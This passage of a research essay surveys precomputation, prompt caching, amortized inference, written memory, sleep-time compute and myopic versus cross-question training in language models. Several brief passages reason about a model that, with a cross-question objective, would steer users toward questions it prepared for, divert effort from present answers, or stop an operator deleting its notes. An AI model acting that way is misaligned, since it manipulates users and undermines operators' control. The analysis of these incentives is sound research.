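Stored results can also go out of date. Shahaf and Horvitz considered a server that stores copies of web pages, which might change at any time, and has to decide which ones to fetch again. *Tractable near-optimal policies for crawling* (2018) gives an exact method for finding the best randomized policy, using on the order of n log n operations for n pages. In experiments, a fixed schedule based on that policy reached 99% of the optimum. Keeping stored results up to date can thus use computation indefinitely, even if no new kinds of question arrive.

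### Work that serves many questions

The general method in the two-day example was useful for all ten of tomorrow's questions. Shahaf and Horvitz extend the theory to cases like this by dividing problems into subtasks. The probability that the system will need a subtask is the sum of the probabilities of all the problems that contain it. If the subtasks don't depend on one another, the system should complete them in order of that probability, highest first.

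If the next problem will be one of three, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the last two begin with the same calculation, the system should do that calculation first. It has a 0.6 probability of being needed, even though neither problem that uses it is the most likely. Similarly, proving a lemma that ten questions need can be the best use of idle time even if each question has only a 5% chance of coming next. According to the theory, general-purpose results tend to be more worth computing in advance than answers to particular questions, especially when the next question is hard to predict.

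Shahaf and Horvitz prove that finding the best plan becomes NP-hard if some subtasks have to come before others. In their proof, each node and each link of a network is a subtask, and the system can work on a link only after finishing the nodes at both ends. Anyone who found the best plan could then tell whether the network contains k nodes that are all linked to each other, a problem already known to be hard. They also show that planning is NP-hard when the returns to work on each problem can follow any pattern. For that case they give a fast approximation that guarantees about 32% of the best possible value and a slower one that guarantees about 63%.

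A system can prepare without predicting particular questions. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with an invented example. Four blocks of text arrive one at a time over three seconds, a question about them arrives at 4 seconds, and the answer is due at 4.5 seconds. The system can wait for the question and then count only what it needs to answer it. It can build a general index as the text arrives, which takes three times as much work per block but supports every question in the set. Or it can guess the question, do the counting in advance, and check the guess when the real question arrives.

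| Strategy | Answer ready at | Processor time used |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the question | 5.25 s | 1.25 s |
| Build a general index | 4.25 s | 3.25 s |
| Guess the question, correctly | 4.50 s | 1.75 s |
| Guess the question, wrongly | 5.50 s | 2.75 s |

If the guess is right 60% of the time, guessing produces a correct answer on time that often, while the index always does. But guessing uses only 2.15 seconds of processor time on average. If the budget is 3.5 seconds, the system should build the index. If it is 2.75 seconds, the system can't complete the index, and guessing is the only one of the three strategies that ever meets the deadline. Zhang says that the numbers are assumptions, not measurements of any language model, and that a partial index might do better than any of these strategies.

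All of this work serves a single question whose text arrives late. An answerer that is myopic per question could therefore build the index too, if its designers count the reading period as part of the question. Preparing before the question is known doesn't show that an answerer has a cross-question objective. It would be stronger evidence if the answerer kept improving the index after answering.

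### When advance work has to be paid for

Horvitz's idle seconds are free because the system can't use them for anything else. Many language-model systems pay for each fragment of text they process, so a wrong guess costs money. Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, proposes a rule for systems that can start a later step early by guessing the result of an earlier one. If the guess is right with probability P, the expected value of starting early is

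P × (value of the time saved) − (1 − P) × (cost of the step).

Running a step early adds no cost if the guess is right, because the system would have had to run the step anyway. If a step costs 2 cents and running it early would save 5 cents' worth of time, the expected value is positive when P, the probability that the guess is right, is above about 29%. The operator can require a larger margin, and the most cautious setting raises the threshold in this example to about 57%. Fareed excludes steps with effects that the system can't undo, such as sending an email. So far the rule has only been checked on synthetic data.

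Working ahead can save time but usually not computation. *LazyAgent* (2026) makes this point about a system that already stores and reuses its results. Because the system never computes the same step twice, working ahead can only move computation earlier, and a wrong guess adds to it. In the paper's tests, working ahead made sessions 11% to 22% faster at no extra cost when at least half of the program's steps were eventually covered. At 12.5% coverage, it added 30% to the cost and saved no time.

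The same reasoning applies to the general method in the two-day example. If the answerer could do that work just as well tomorrow, it should save the units and wait until it has seen the questions. Doing the work today makes sense if unused units expire overnight or if tomorrow's users won't wait. So an answerer has more reason to turn computation into stored results when its budget expires than when it carries over.

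### Where the interest in later questions comes from

Horvitz assumes that future questions matter. He defines EVP as an improvement in future performance and asks how to maximise it. Designers who want a system to do well on later questions can use his theorems to decide how it should spend idle time, but the theorems don't address whether a system built only to answer the present question would develop that goal.

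Designers of recent language-model agents make the same choice explicitly. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes ProAct, an agent that predicts what its user will need next and prepares for it between messages. Its stated objective is the expected future benefit of the preparation, minus weighted penalties for interrupting the user, using computation and making things up. The agent can't observe the future benefit, so it scores each predicted need for relevance, missing knowledge, added value and timeliness, and researches it further only if the score passes a threshold. In tests with simulated users, the method cut the average number of turns from 8.11 to 6.91. The tests favoured the method because Hu and colleagues built them around needs that follow predictably from earlier ones.

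As with a shared budget, a separate scheduler in Horvitz's framework can weigh the questions against each other while the solver remains myopic.

The theory also assumes fixed hardware. The scheduler can move computing time from one problem to another, or from the present question to later ones, but it cannot acquire a faster processor or more memory. Horvitz mentions only in passing that related models could predict the value of additional memory and computing.

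The probabilities of the questions are also fixed, which is less realistic for an answerer that talks to its users. Horvitz notes that what the user of a diagnostic program reports next depends partly on which tests the program recommends. In the example with three problems, the expected delay after 10 seconds of preparation is 2.0 seconds. If the answerer could word its present answer to make the prepared question 70% likely instead of 50%, the expected delay would fall to 1.2 seconds without further computation. An answerer built to minimise delay over the whole stream, and able to choose its wording, would therefore have an incentive to steer users towards questions it had already prepared for.

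## How do language-model systems reuse work, and who decides what to keep?

The developer who builds an application, the company that runs the model, the training process, or the model itself can decide which results a language-model system prepares and stores. The table lists five forms of reuse, starting with those the model does not control.

| Form of reuse | What the system stores | Who chooses it | Does the choice depend on expected later questions? |
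|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt caching | Internal states for the start of a prompt | The developer, or a default rule | Yes, if the developer makes a forecast |
| Answer caching | Finished answers | The operator | Yes, through a list of questions or past frequencies |
| Amortized inference | A network's weights | The training process | Only through how often each kind of question appears in training |
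| Written memory | Notes or structured records | Often the model, under instructions | As far as the instructions ask for it |
| Background work | New inferences about material the system already has | The operator starts it, and the model often picks the content | Yes |

### Cached prompts and cached answers

A language model reads a prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes internal states, called key-value states, which it uses when processing later tokens. Prompt caching stores these states so that the model can reuse them, instead of recomputing them, when a later request starts with exactly the same tokens.

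This form of reuse is routine in commercial systems. OpenAI enables it by default on supported models. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, developers opt in on the company's ordinary interface, while its Managed Agents service always caches. The cache only saves the work of reprocessing text that hasn't changed, and doesn't give the model a memory of earlier conversations. In Claude Code, a coding agent, the model keeps nothing between requests, according to Anthropic's guide to the product, so the application sends the whole conversation again each time.

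AWS, Amazon's cloud service, distinguishes implicit caching, in which the system automatically looks for prompt beginnings it can reuse, from explicit caching, in which the developer marks them.

A developer who marks part of a prompt for storage is predicting that a later request will reuse it. On OpenAI's recent models, storing the start of a prompt for 30 minutes costs 1.25 times the normal price of processing it, and reading it back usually costs 0.1 times that price. Storing therefore adds 0.25 times the normal price now and saves 0.9 times that price on each reuse. If at most one more request could reuse the text, storing is worthwhile when the chance of that request is above about 28%. Storing for at least 12 hours costs 2.5 times the normal price, so it is worthwhile only if the developer expects more than about 1.7 reuses. OpenAI also lets developers "prewarm" the cache by processing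 shared instructions before the user has asked anything. This is precomputation in Horvitz's sense, but the developer requests it and the model produces no output.

Default rules rely on a cruder forecast. Anthropic's cache entries last five minutes, and each use renews them at no extra cost. Engineers set this rule once for all users, on the assumption that content used recently will soon be used again.

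A system can also store whole answers. *Attention Once Is All You Need*, a 2026 paper on streaming inference, describes "Flash Queries" for settings such as market data, where new figures arrive every few seconds or minutes and the processor is idle in between. During these gaps, the system uses the latest data to answer a registered list of questions, and a user who asks one of them gets the stored answer. *Context Recycling for Long-Horizon LLM Inference* (2026) describes a nightly job that reruns the previous day's 50 most common queries on fresh data. The job takes about ten minutes and is part of a longer routine that also calculates standard business figures and looks for anomalies.

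Both systems do work for questions that nobody has asked yet. They rank or select those questions without using the model; one uses a list and the other a count. If the model generates the answers, it only answers each query it is given.

### Inference stored in weights

A network's weights also store past work. *Amortized inference* is the usual term for reusing the results of past inference, stored or learned, so that later questions take less computation. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, described it as doing computation upfront to answer a wide range of later queries quickly. Their algorithms learned to work backwards from observations to likely causes, so they didn't have to search for an explanation from scratch each time.

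Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, argued that people do something similar. They call an algorithm *memoryless* if it handles each query independently. Such an algorithm does as much work on a repeated query as on a new one.

In one experiment, 146 people saw a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. An officer had a 70% chance of defecting if his superior defected and a 30% chance if the superior stayed loyal. Participants judged whether a particular officer would defect, given what some of the others had done. One of the harder questions contained an easier one as a step. When the easier question came first, people's answers to it predicted their answers to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). When it came afterwards, they didn't (−0.11). In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster if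 they had seen the easier one first. The differences between the two orders were only just statistically significant in both experiments, so this is modest evidence. The results also illustrate a drawback of reuse, because people who misjudged the easier question tended to carry the mistake into the harder one.

Gershman and Goodman's examples involve separate stored results. A neural network takes reuse further by using one set of weights for every question. *Everything Is Prediction*, a 2026 review, contrasts this amortized approach with *per-instance* inference, which solves each case from scratch. An amortized network learns a general mapping once and then answers each new case in a single pass. The accuracy it loses by not working on each case individually is called the *amortization gap*.

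Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured this gap. A variational autoencoder is a model that learns to describe each image by a few hidden variables. One part of it, the recognition network, looks at an image x and outputs q, an approximate probability distribution over those variables. A score L[q] rises as the approximation improves. If q* is the best distribution of the same type for that particular image, then

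amortization gap = L[q*] − L[q].

Cremer and colleagues found q* by running a separate optimization for each image. With a simple type of distribution, the average gap was 1.34 nats (a unit of log-probability) for handwritten digits, 4.22 for pictures of clothing and 37.47 for simplified colour photographs. The gap made up 48%, 58% and 72% of the total error in inference, respectively. The images came from the training set, so the gap wasn't caused by unfamiliar images. A larger recognition network reduced the gap on clothing to 3.09 nats. The experiments show that sharing can make inference much less accurate, but they don't measure the corresponding loss in a language model.

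Training can leave a shared network less accurate on some questions so that it does better on others, because it adjusts the weights to minimise the average error and a network of limited size can't fit every case. Suppose a very small network has to give the same number in reply to two kinds of question. The correct answer is 0 for the common kind, which makes up 90% of the questions, and 10 for the rare kind, which makes up the other 10%. An output of 1 minimises the average squared error, but it is wrong by 1 on the common questions and by 9 on the rare ones. Working out each answer separately would avoid both errors.

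In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) use this idea to explain biases in human reasoning. They propose that the brain has a limited recognition model that becomes more accurate on probable queries than on improbable ones. In their experiment, changing the mix of queries changed the kind of mistake people made.

The small network gave up accuracy on rare questions for accuracy on common ones during training. It would still answer 1 to a rare question even if no common question ever came again, because nothing in it represents future questions. Poor answers to rare questions are therefore no evidence that a model has a cross-question objective.

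The gap is also a reason to use computation when answering a question. Cremer and colleagues describe earlier hybrid methods that start from the network's output and then optimize further for the individual case. A language model that reasons at length about a hard question does something comparable. Its weights produce a quick first guess, and the reasoning uses more computation on that question alone.

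### Memory that the model writes

Notes, a kind of persistent memory, are the first form of reuse in which the model can choose what to keep. Their usefulness depends on what the model writes down before it receives the question.

Designers choose how much work a system does when it stores new material. *Panini* (2026) does most of its work at that stage, turning the material into a network of questions and answers linked by the people and things they mention. To retrieve evidence for a later question, it follows a chain of these links without further calls to a language model. On six question-answering benchmarks, *Panini* had the best average performance of the systems compared and gave the model 2 to 30 times fewer tokens of context than competitive alternatives. It was also much better at declining to answer when the evidence was missing.

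*Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) describes a system that leaves more of the work until the question arrives. The system builds a workspace once and reuses it for every query, but a "Researcher" searches the workspace afresh each time. This makes it slower to answer than memory systems that retrieve once, but nobody has to guess in advance which details will matter.

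The Researcher may take up to 20 rounds per query, but the median was 3 on three benchmarks and 6 on the fourth. Stopping early means only that the search had found enough, since unused rounds don't carry over and so can't help with later queries.

A written memory can also preserve mistakes. Zhang points out that deleting a false assumption from a note may not remove its influence, because a summary may already include it without recording where it came from. Repairing the memory may then mean rebuilding it from an earlier version. The risk is greater when the model stores guesses alongside facts, as it does in the best-known system for working between requests.

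### Sleep-time compute

Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, tested what a language model gains from working on a text before it knows the question. They split a prompt into a context c, such as a document or a codebase, and a question q. Normally the model gets both together and produces an answer a using a budget B:

T_B(q, c) → a.

In their method, the model first rewrites the context as c′, which adds inferences that might be useful later. When the question arrives, the model answers from the rewritten version with a much smaller budget b:

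S(c) → c′, then T_b(q, c′) → a.

The model could call a function named *rethink_memory* up to ten times, each time replacing the stored text with a new version. Its instructions were to draw all the logical conclusions and potential hypotheses it could. The operator decided when the model would prepare and for what purpose, while the model decided what to write.

Lin and colleagues made suitable tests by taking existing maths problems and separating the final question from the rest of the text. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on Stateful GSM-Symbolic, which has 7,500 school-level problems. They tested o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on Stateful AIME, which has 60 much harder competition problems.

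With preparation, the models needed about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy, not counting the tokens spent preparing. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the school-level problems and up to 18% on the competition problems, though on the school-level problems five parallel rewrites of the context generally did better than ten. The model o1 gained little on the competition problems.

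To test whether the models could have guessed the question, Lin and colleagues gave them only the context and asked them to answer the most likely question. The models did much worse this way, so the final sentence contained information that they couldn't predict from the context.

Still, the "later question" in these tests was the last sentence of the same problem, so a system that optimizes only for the current question could also prepare for it. A third dataset is a better test of a stream because each context comes with about ten extra questions, written by o3-mini.

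In this test, Lin and colleagues charged ten times as much for a token produced while a user waits as for one produced in advance. The average cost per question was up to 2.5 times lower with ten questions per context than with one. With few questions, preparing in advance could raise the total cost.

The result depends heavily on the assumed prices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparation takes 3,000 tokens and reduces the tokens needed per question from 400 to 100.

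| Price of a token while the user waits | Questions per context | Cost per question without preparation | Cost per question with preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 4,000 | 1,300 |
| 1 | 10 | 400 | 400 |

At equal prices, the savings from ten questions barely cover the cost of the preparation. The large saving in the middle row comes both from sharing work and from doing it when compute is cheaper.

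The extra questions were also fairly easy to answer. For example, one generated question was how many rings are on a tower, and the context already included the fact that the tower has 28 stacking rings. Real users' questions about a document may have less in common.

### When preparation doesn't help

Preparation helped more when questions were more predictable, as the theory of precomputation would suggest. Lin and colleagues found this by sorting the school-level problems into five groups according to how much probability another model, Llama 2 70B, gave to each question after reading the context. But they note that the more predictable questions were also far simpler, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of predictability and difficulty.

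Preparation slightly hurt performance on the school-level problems when the model had a generous budget after the question arrived. Lin and colleagues suspect that the prepared text distracted the model with inferences irrelevant to the actual question.

Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in a programming test with 33 proposed changes to two software projects. The agent prepared by studying related changes and exploring the code. At low budgets, this reduced the tokens needed afterwards by a factor of up to about 1.5. At high budgets, the agent did better without it. Lin and colleagues think the prepared agent edited more files because it had explored more, including some it should have left alone. The score measured only whether the agent edited the right files, not whether its code worked. The designers also chose the related changes knowing which task was coming, which a real system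 couldn't do.

Later systems vary how much they prepare. *StreamAhead* (2026) processes video before anyone asks about it and keeps each segment at one of three stages of completion. When a question arrives, the system finishes only the segments it retrieves. It assembles a temporary context for that question without changing the stored versions.

*Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) applies the idea within the model, which pauses at set intervals to process a window of text more deeply. This extra work doesn't slow text generation between pauses. Designs that do the extra processing for every token took about 3.7 times as long to generate text. One of them did better at most positions in the text, but the model with pauses did better once enough context had built up. The designers built the preparation into the architecture, so the model doesn't decide whether to prepare.

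### Preparing as the present task

For the competition problems, Lin and colleagues told the model that the rest of the problem would arrive later, and instructed it to predict how the problem might continue and to compute results that could help. Its notes for questions it hadn't seen may therefore reflect these instructions rather than any concern for the questions.

The preparation request is therefore the current question. If its score is rₙ, a model that gives no weight to rₙ₊₁ or any later score still has a strong incentive to write good notes. A model with a cross-question objective would write them too, so we can't tell from the notes which kind of model wrote them.

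To write notes that help later, a model has to predict later questions, but its objective need not include doing well on them. Once a myopic model has finished its notes and moved on to an unrelated question, it has no reason to cut its answer short to improve the notes, or to stop an operator from deleting them. A model with a cross-question objective could have a reason to do both.

Even notes that nobody requested in the conversation are weak evidence, because the operator may have given the model a standing instruction to save anything useful, or training may have left it with a habit of taking notes. The evidence would be stronger if the model kept diverting effort from its answers after the operator had told it to stop, although a strong habit could also cause that.

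Lin and colleagues prompted existing models and did not train them on the results, so nothing rewarded the models for how their notes affected later answers. If developers instead train a model to write memory and score it by the answers that follow, training rewards it for writing memory that helps with later questions.

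## What does a model learn when later outputs count in its training?

Training can credit each output only for its own quality, or also for how much it helps with later outputs. The obvious hypothesis is that a model learns to do work that helps later outputs if and only if training credits it for that help. Experiments within single texts, on memory that lasts across tasks, and on repeated attempts at one task mostly fit this hypothesis. The main exception is a memory system that learned to do such work without the credit.

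### Preparing for later tokens in the same text

Language models learn mostly by predicting each token of a text from the tokens before it. The error at each position depends only on the next token, but preparing for later tokens may still help the model. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each position can read the internal states of earlier positions. Researchers have found that these states contain information about tokens well beyond the next one.

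Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked how that information gets there. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something at one position that doesn't help there but will help later. In the alternative, *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps with the present token, and the result happens to be useful at later positions too. Only pre-caching takes resources away from the present prediction.

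Training moves the model's weights in whatever direction reduces the total error. Let ℓᵢ be the error at position i, and θᵢ the weights as the model uses them at position i. (The weights are the same at every position, but separate labels show where each adjustment comes from.) The direction depends on

gradient = Σ ∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + Σ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ,

where the first sum covers every position i and the second covers every pair in which j comes after i. The first sum improves each position's own prediction. The second adjusts the work at each position to reduce errors further on, so it is the part that can teach pre-caching.

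*Myopic training* deletes the second sum. Later positions can still read earlier states, but they read a copy that passes no gradient back. Training this way can still produce breadcrumbs, but it doesn't reward pre-caching. The *myopia gap* is how much worse the best myopic model does than the best ordinary one. Wu and colleagues estimated it by training one model of each kind.

Demski's argument that supervised learning gives no credit for making a later question easier was about questions linked by training updates. Within one text, the second sum does give that credit. The training text is fixed, so the model can earn the credit only by computing states that later positions will use, not by steering the text towards predictable words.

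To test whether transformers can learn to pre-cache, Wu and colleagues designed a task that requires it. A small two-layer model reads a sequence of 64 random numbers. With probability p, the correct output at a position is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers x. Otherwise it is the current number. Computing the sine for the current number therefore never helps with the current output. But computing ten sines at once in the last layer is very hard for such a small model, so it does much better if each position computes one sine in the first layer for later positions to add up.

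| Chance p that an output needs earlier sines | Error, ordinary training | Error, myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

Dividing the errors by p makes the rows comparable. A model that always answered zero would score 1.26, so at p = 1 myopic training taught the model nothing useful.

In the top row, where p is 0.01, a given sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed (0.99 multiplied by itself ten times), yet the ordinary model still learned to calculate it. Wu and colleagues confirmed this by looking inside the model. After the first layer, a linear formula could recover the sine of the current number but not the sines of earlier ones. After the second layer, it could recover those too. This is precomputation in Horvitz's sense, with a low probability of use. But the first layer had little else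 to compute in this task, so the result doesn't show how much present accuracy a model would give up for later positions.

### How much of this happens in ordinary text?

Wu and colleagues then trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 4.6 million short sequences of ordinary text. They measured cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the right token. It was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that couldn't read earlier states. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier states, so most of what GPT-2 passes from one position to later ones seems to be breadcrumbs.

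They also estimated how much accuracy on the next token the ordinary model gives up by preparing for later ones. They trained another GPT-2 that read the ordinary model's stored states but only had to predict the next token. It reached a loss of 3.26, only 0.02 better than the ordinary model, so ordinary GPT-2 gives up very little. It does give up some accuracy, because the fully myopic model was better at the very start of a sequence, where it could put all its computation into the next token. The myopic model fell behind later in the text, where the ordinary model could use more preparation from earlier tokens.

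Wu and colleagues compared ordinary and myopic training on eight models from the Pythia family, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From the 70-million-parameter model upwards, the gap between the two kinds of training grew with model size. They conclude that the larger models plan for the future in a way that small ones can't.

The growth is probably real, but its size is hard to interpret. The experiments started from released Pythia models, which had already had ordinary training, and briefly trained them further with either ordinary or myopic training. A larger model may simply have had more pre-caching to unlearn in the time available. The sequences were only 64 tokens long, which limits how far ahead any model could usefully prepare. Even the largest of these models is small by current standards, so the experiments are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of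 how much current systems rely on it.

Wu and colleagues found a related effect in multiplication problems. Models can sometimes use meaningless filler tokens to do extra computation, and the tests suggested that this depends on pre-caching. That makes sense, because the model has no prediction worth working on at a filler position.

A single training text may contain several questions, as a conversation transcript does. Ordinary training then assigns credit for later answers to the states the model computed while reading and answering earlier questions, so it doesn't train the model to disregard later questions when working on the current one. But it assigns this credit only within the text the model processes at once.

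### Teaching a model to write memory

Notes in a persistent memory can link questions that are weeks apart, but gradients can't pass through them, because a note is ordinary text stored outside the network. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning and reward the model for notes that turn out to be useful. But a note may become useful only many conversations later, when somebody asks a question it helps answer, and most notes never come up in any test question.

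In *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe a Tencent model used only to write memory for other models. They point out that giving every note the score of the final answer rewards useless notes when the answer is right and punishes good notes when a single bad one makes the answer wrong.

Their solution is to bring the later questions forward. They divide conversations into chunks of about ten turns, and the writer works through up to five chunks in a row. The system then tests the resulting memory with questions that Fei and colleagues had prepared from the same conversation. One frozen model answers from whatever entries the system retrieves, and another grades the answers. Since neither of them learns, a better score has to come from better notes. The writer's score for chunk t is

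s[t] = recall[t] + 2 × outcome[t] − 0.3 × growth[t].

The recall term measures whether facts that first appeared in chunk t can still be recovered at the end. The outcome term comes from questions that draw on several chunks. Suppose a user mentions in one chunk that a meeting will be in Lisbon, and three chunks later that it has moved to May. If a question then asked when and where the meeting is, the earlier chunk would get credit for the place and the later one for the date.

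So a note earns credit from later questions, but only within its batch of five chunks. The system then keeps the best of eight candidate memories and carries it into the next batch. If a note in that memory later causes a wrong answer, the model loses no credit for having written it. Facts from earlier batches can provide context for new questions, but they earn no credit. The incentivized episode therefore lasts only about fifty turns, even though the model is meant to manage long-term memory.

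The resulting habits may still be useful over much longer spans. A note that records an exact name or date will help with a question next year as well as one in the next chunk, and the model can learn to record such details without getting credit for next year's answer.

### A reward for hoarding

If training rewarded only recall, the best policy would be to store everything, a form of stockpiling that results from counting later answers. Fei and colleagues counter this in two ways. Some questions are traps about material that doesn't belong in long-term memory, such as an assistant's generic encouragement, and the right answer is that the memory contains no such record. The growth term also penalizes the writer when the memory expands too much relative to the chunk's length.

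Growth up to a lower threshold incurs no penalty, and growth halfway between that and the upper threshold incurs only about 18% of the full penalty. The full penalty is 0.3 and the outcome term counts double, so an improvement of more than 0.15 in that term would outweigh it. The penalty therefore makes storage a tradeoff against outcomes, much as an allocator can weigh computation against its benefits.

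On 20% samples of several benchmarks, the trained writer averaged 55.49, compared with 47.66 for the model it started from and 54.62 for Claude Opus 5, a much larger general-purpose model. In a memory framework not used in its training, it scored 56.89, compared with 54.04 for Opus 5. In two of the other three frameworks, its lead over Opus 5 was negligible, at 0.02 points or less.

These results don't isolate the effect of the credit. Before the reinforcement learning, the writer had learned to imitate a larger model, and Fei and colleagues report no runs with any part of the training left out. The gain of nearly eight points over the starting model could come largely from the imitation.

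Developers can also teach good note-taking with a reward that doesn't depend on later questions. Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMEM*, argue that a correct final answer can hide a damaged note that causes trouble later. Their reward combines the final score with a frozen language model's judgment of whether each update keeps the important new information, leaves valid old entries intact and adds nothing unsupported. Compared with the best competing system on each type of error, their model made 40% fewer omissions, 79% fewer corruptions of existing entries and 50% fewer unsupported additions. Because part of the reward came from judging each update directly, these results are only weak evidence that credit from later answers improves note-taking.

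In both systems, one model writes the notes and a separate model answers the questions, so neither experiment tests whether training would make a model give a worse answer now to write better notes for later.

### Rewarding the use of memory instead

Another way to avoid the delay is to wait until a new task arrives before deciding what matters from earlier ones. The system in *Just-in-Time Memory* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the complete record of every task that a judge model marks as solved. When a new task arrives, a keyword search finds records of similar tasks. A *curator* model reads them together with the new task and writes a short briefing, which another model uses to carry out the task. The system then discards the briefing. The curator is rewarded for success on that one task, so it receives credit immediately.

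Zhou and colleagues compared this with SkillOS, which trains a curator to write reusable skills after each task. SkillOS has to group related tasks in training so that a skill gets used soon enough to earn a reward. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The same small model, Qwen3-8B, filled every role.

| System | ALFWorld | WebShop |
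|---|---|---|
| No memory | 47.9% | 9.8% |
| SkillOS, untrained curator | 53.1% | 13.6% |
| SkillOS, trained curator | 61.2% | 16.5% |
| Just-in-Time Memory, untrained curator | 60.5% | 11.7% |
| Just-in-Time Memory, trained curator | 77.4% | 32.8% |

Training added 8.1 and 2.9 points to SkillOS, and 16.9 and 21.1 points to Just-in-Time Memory. We'd expect this gap if delayed credit is harder to learn from, but it may have other causes. The just-in-time curator also knows which task it is writing for, and when Zhou and colleagues hid the task from it, success fell by up to 11.4 points on ALFWorld. The rewards differed too, since SkillOS also uses a judge's assessment of each skill's quality. Just-in-Time Memory's lead over SkillOS on ALFWorld shrank from 16.2 points to 6.0 when Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the tasks.

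The trained curator had learned to use past work. When the search returned nothing, the curator did no better than the untrained one, and sometimes worse. But it hadn't learned to produce anything for later tasks, and its training didn't reward doing so. Zhou and colleagues say the whole system's goal is total success over a stream of tasks. However, they trained the curator with a fixed collection of records, so nothing it wrote could affect a later training task.

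In use, the curator's briefings affect later tasks because each successful task adds a record to the collection. A curator with a cross-question objective might recommend a slower approach today because it would leave a more instructive record, but this curator's training never rewarded that. The investment in later tasks comes from the designers' rule of storing only successful attempts. When the system also kept failed attempts, labelled as failures, the success rate with the untrained curator fell by 1.5 to 2.9 points on ALFWorld.

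### Maintenance that earns no credit

A memory that keeps growing also needs maintenance, such as merging duplicate entries and deleting useless ones. Much of the benefit comes later, so maintenance is a good test of whether a system will do useful work when its training gives it no credit for later benefits.

*Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemCon, a controller that chooses among nine memory actions while an agent works on a task. It can retrieve a few entries or many, insert a plan that worked before, merge entries, delete entries, or do nothing. The controller is a lookup table with an estimated value for each action in each kind of situation. The language model that carries out the task doesn't learn.

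At the end of a task, the controller gets a reward of 1 for success or −0.5 for failure, with a bonus of up to 0.3 for speed. Every memory action in that task gets a share of the reward, and in one setup the share shrinks by 10% for each memory action that came after it. Results from later tasks don't add to this reward, so maintenance may help those tasks without earning credit for it, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge.

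Over a stream of 400 tasks, maintenance rose from 3.2% of the controller's actions in the first hundred tasks to 14.6% in the last hundred. It should have stayed rare if investment required credit from later tasks. The maintenance also seems to have worked, judging by the number of successes in each hundred tasks.

| Tasks | No maintenance | Maintenance without credit from later tasks | Maintenance with credit from later tasks |
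|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 47 | 46 | 46 |
| 101–200 | 55 | 56 | 56 |
| 201–300 | 57 | 61 | 62 |
| 301–400 | 56 | 64 | 65 |

By the end, the controller that did maintenance had 176 derived rules in its memory, while the one that didn't had 398. When the controller with maintenance searched its memory, 62.5% of the top three results were relevant, compared with 43.8% for the other.

The last column comes from a version that did pass credit for later benefits back, over up to five tasks and with a discount of 0.8 per task. It succeeded only twice more in 400 tasks, which could easily be chance.

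One plausible explanation is that maintenance also helps with the present task. A household task can take up to 30 steps, so deleting useless entries early on can improve what the agent retrieves a few steps later. The controller could then learn maintenance from the reward for the present task alone, and the benefit to later tasks would be a by-product (a breadcrumb on a larger scale). The controller also has a built-in rule that favours actions it has rarely tried, so it would do some maintenance whatever the rewards.

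Credit could also pass between tasks through the lookup table. If maintenance makes later tasks more successful, and the controller does maintenance again during those tasks, the value of maintenance in the table rises partly because of the earlier work. But every other action in those tasks gets the same boost, so this alone wouldn't make maintenance more attractive than the alternatives.

Jiang and colleagues didn't separate these explanations. An experiment could do so by allowing maintenance only after a task's last retrieval, when it can no longer help with that task. If maintenance still became more common, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. For now, the result suggests a weaker version, in which a system can learn to do work that helps later outputs without credit from them if the same work also helps now.

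### Credit across repeated attempts

Ordinary reinforcement learning for agents rewards each attempt at a task separately. This tends to produce *greedy* behaviour, where the agent does what looks best for the current attempt and seldom tries something just to learn from it. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports results consistent with this for a small model, Qwen3-4B. Training with RLOO, a standard method, raised the model's first-attempt success rate on the game MineSweeper from 4.5% to 48.8%. With three attempts, the trained model's success rate was only 51.6%, so the extra attempts succeeded after about one in eighteen first-attempt failures.

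Their alternative, LaMer, trains the agent on a sequence of up to three attempts at the same task. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and starts again from the same position, with its earlier attempts and reflections in view. The sequence ends when it succeeds. If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the rewards from the three attempts, the return for the first one is

G = g₁ + γg₂ + γ²g₃,

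where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. By default γ is 0.6, so success on the second attempt is worth 0.6 to the first attempt, and success on the third is worth 0.36. Training also rewards each reflection for the result of the next attempt, so this is a kind of memory-writing in which credit arrives quickly.

In an invented example of what γ does, an agent has two attempts at a task. A safe plan succeeds 30% of the time on each attempt. An exploratory plan succeeds only 10% of the time on the first attempt but reveals enough to raise the second attempt's chance of success to 70%. The agent makes the second attempt only if the first fails, so the safe plan is worth 0.3 + γ × 0.7 × 0.3, and the exploratory plan is worth 0.1 + γ × 0.9 × 0.7.

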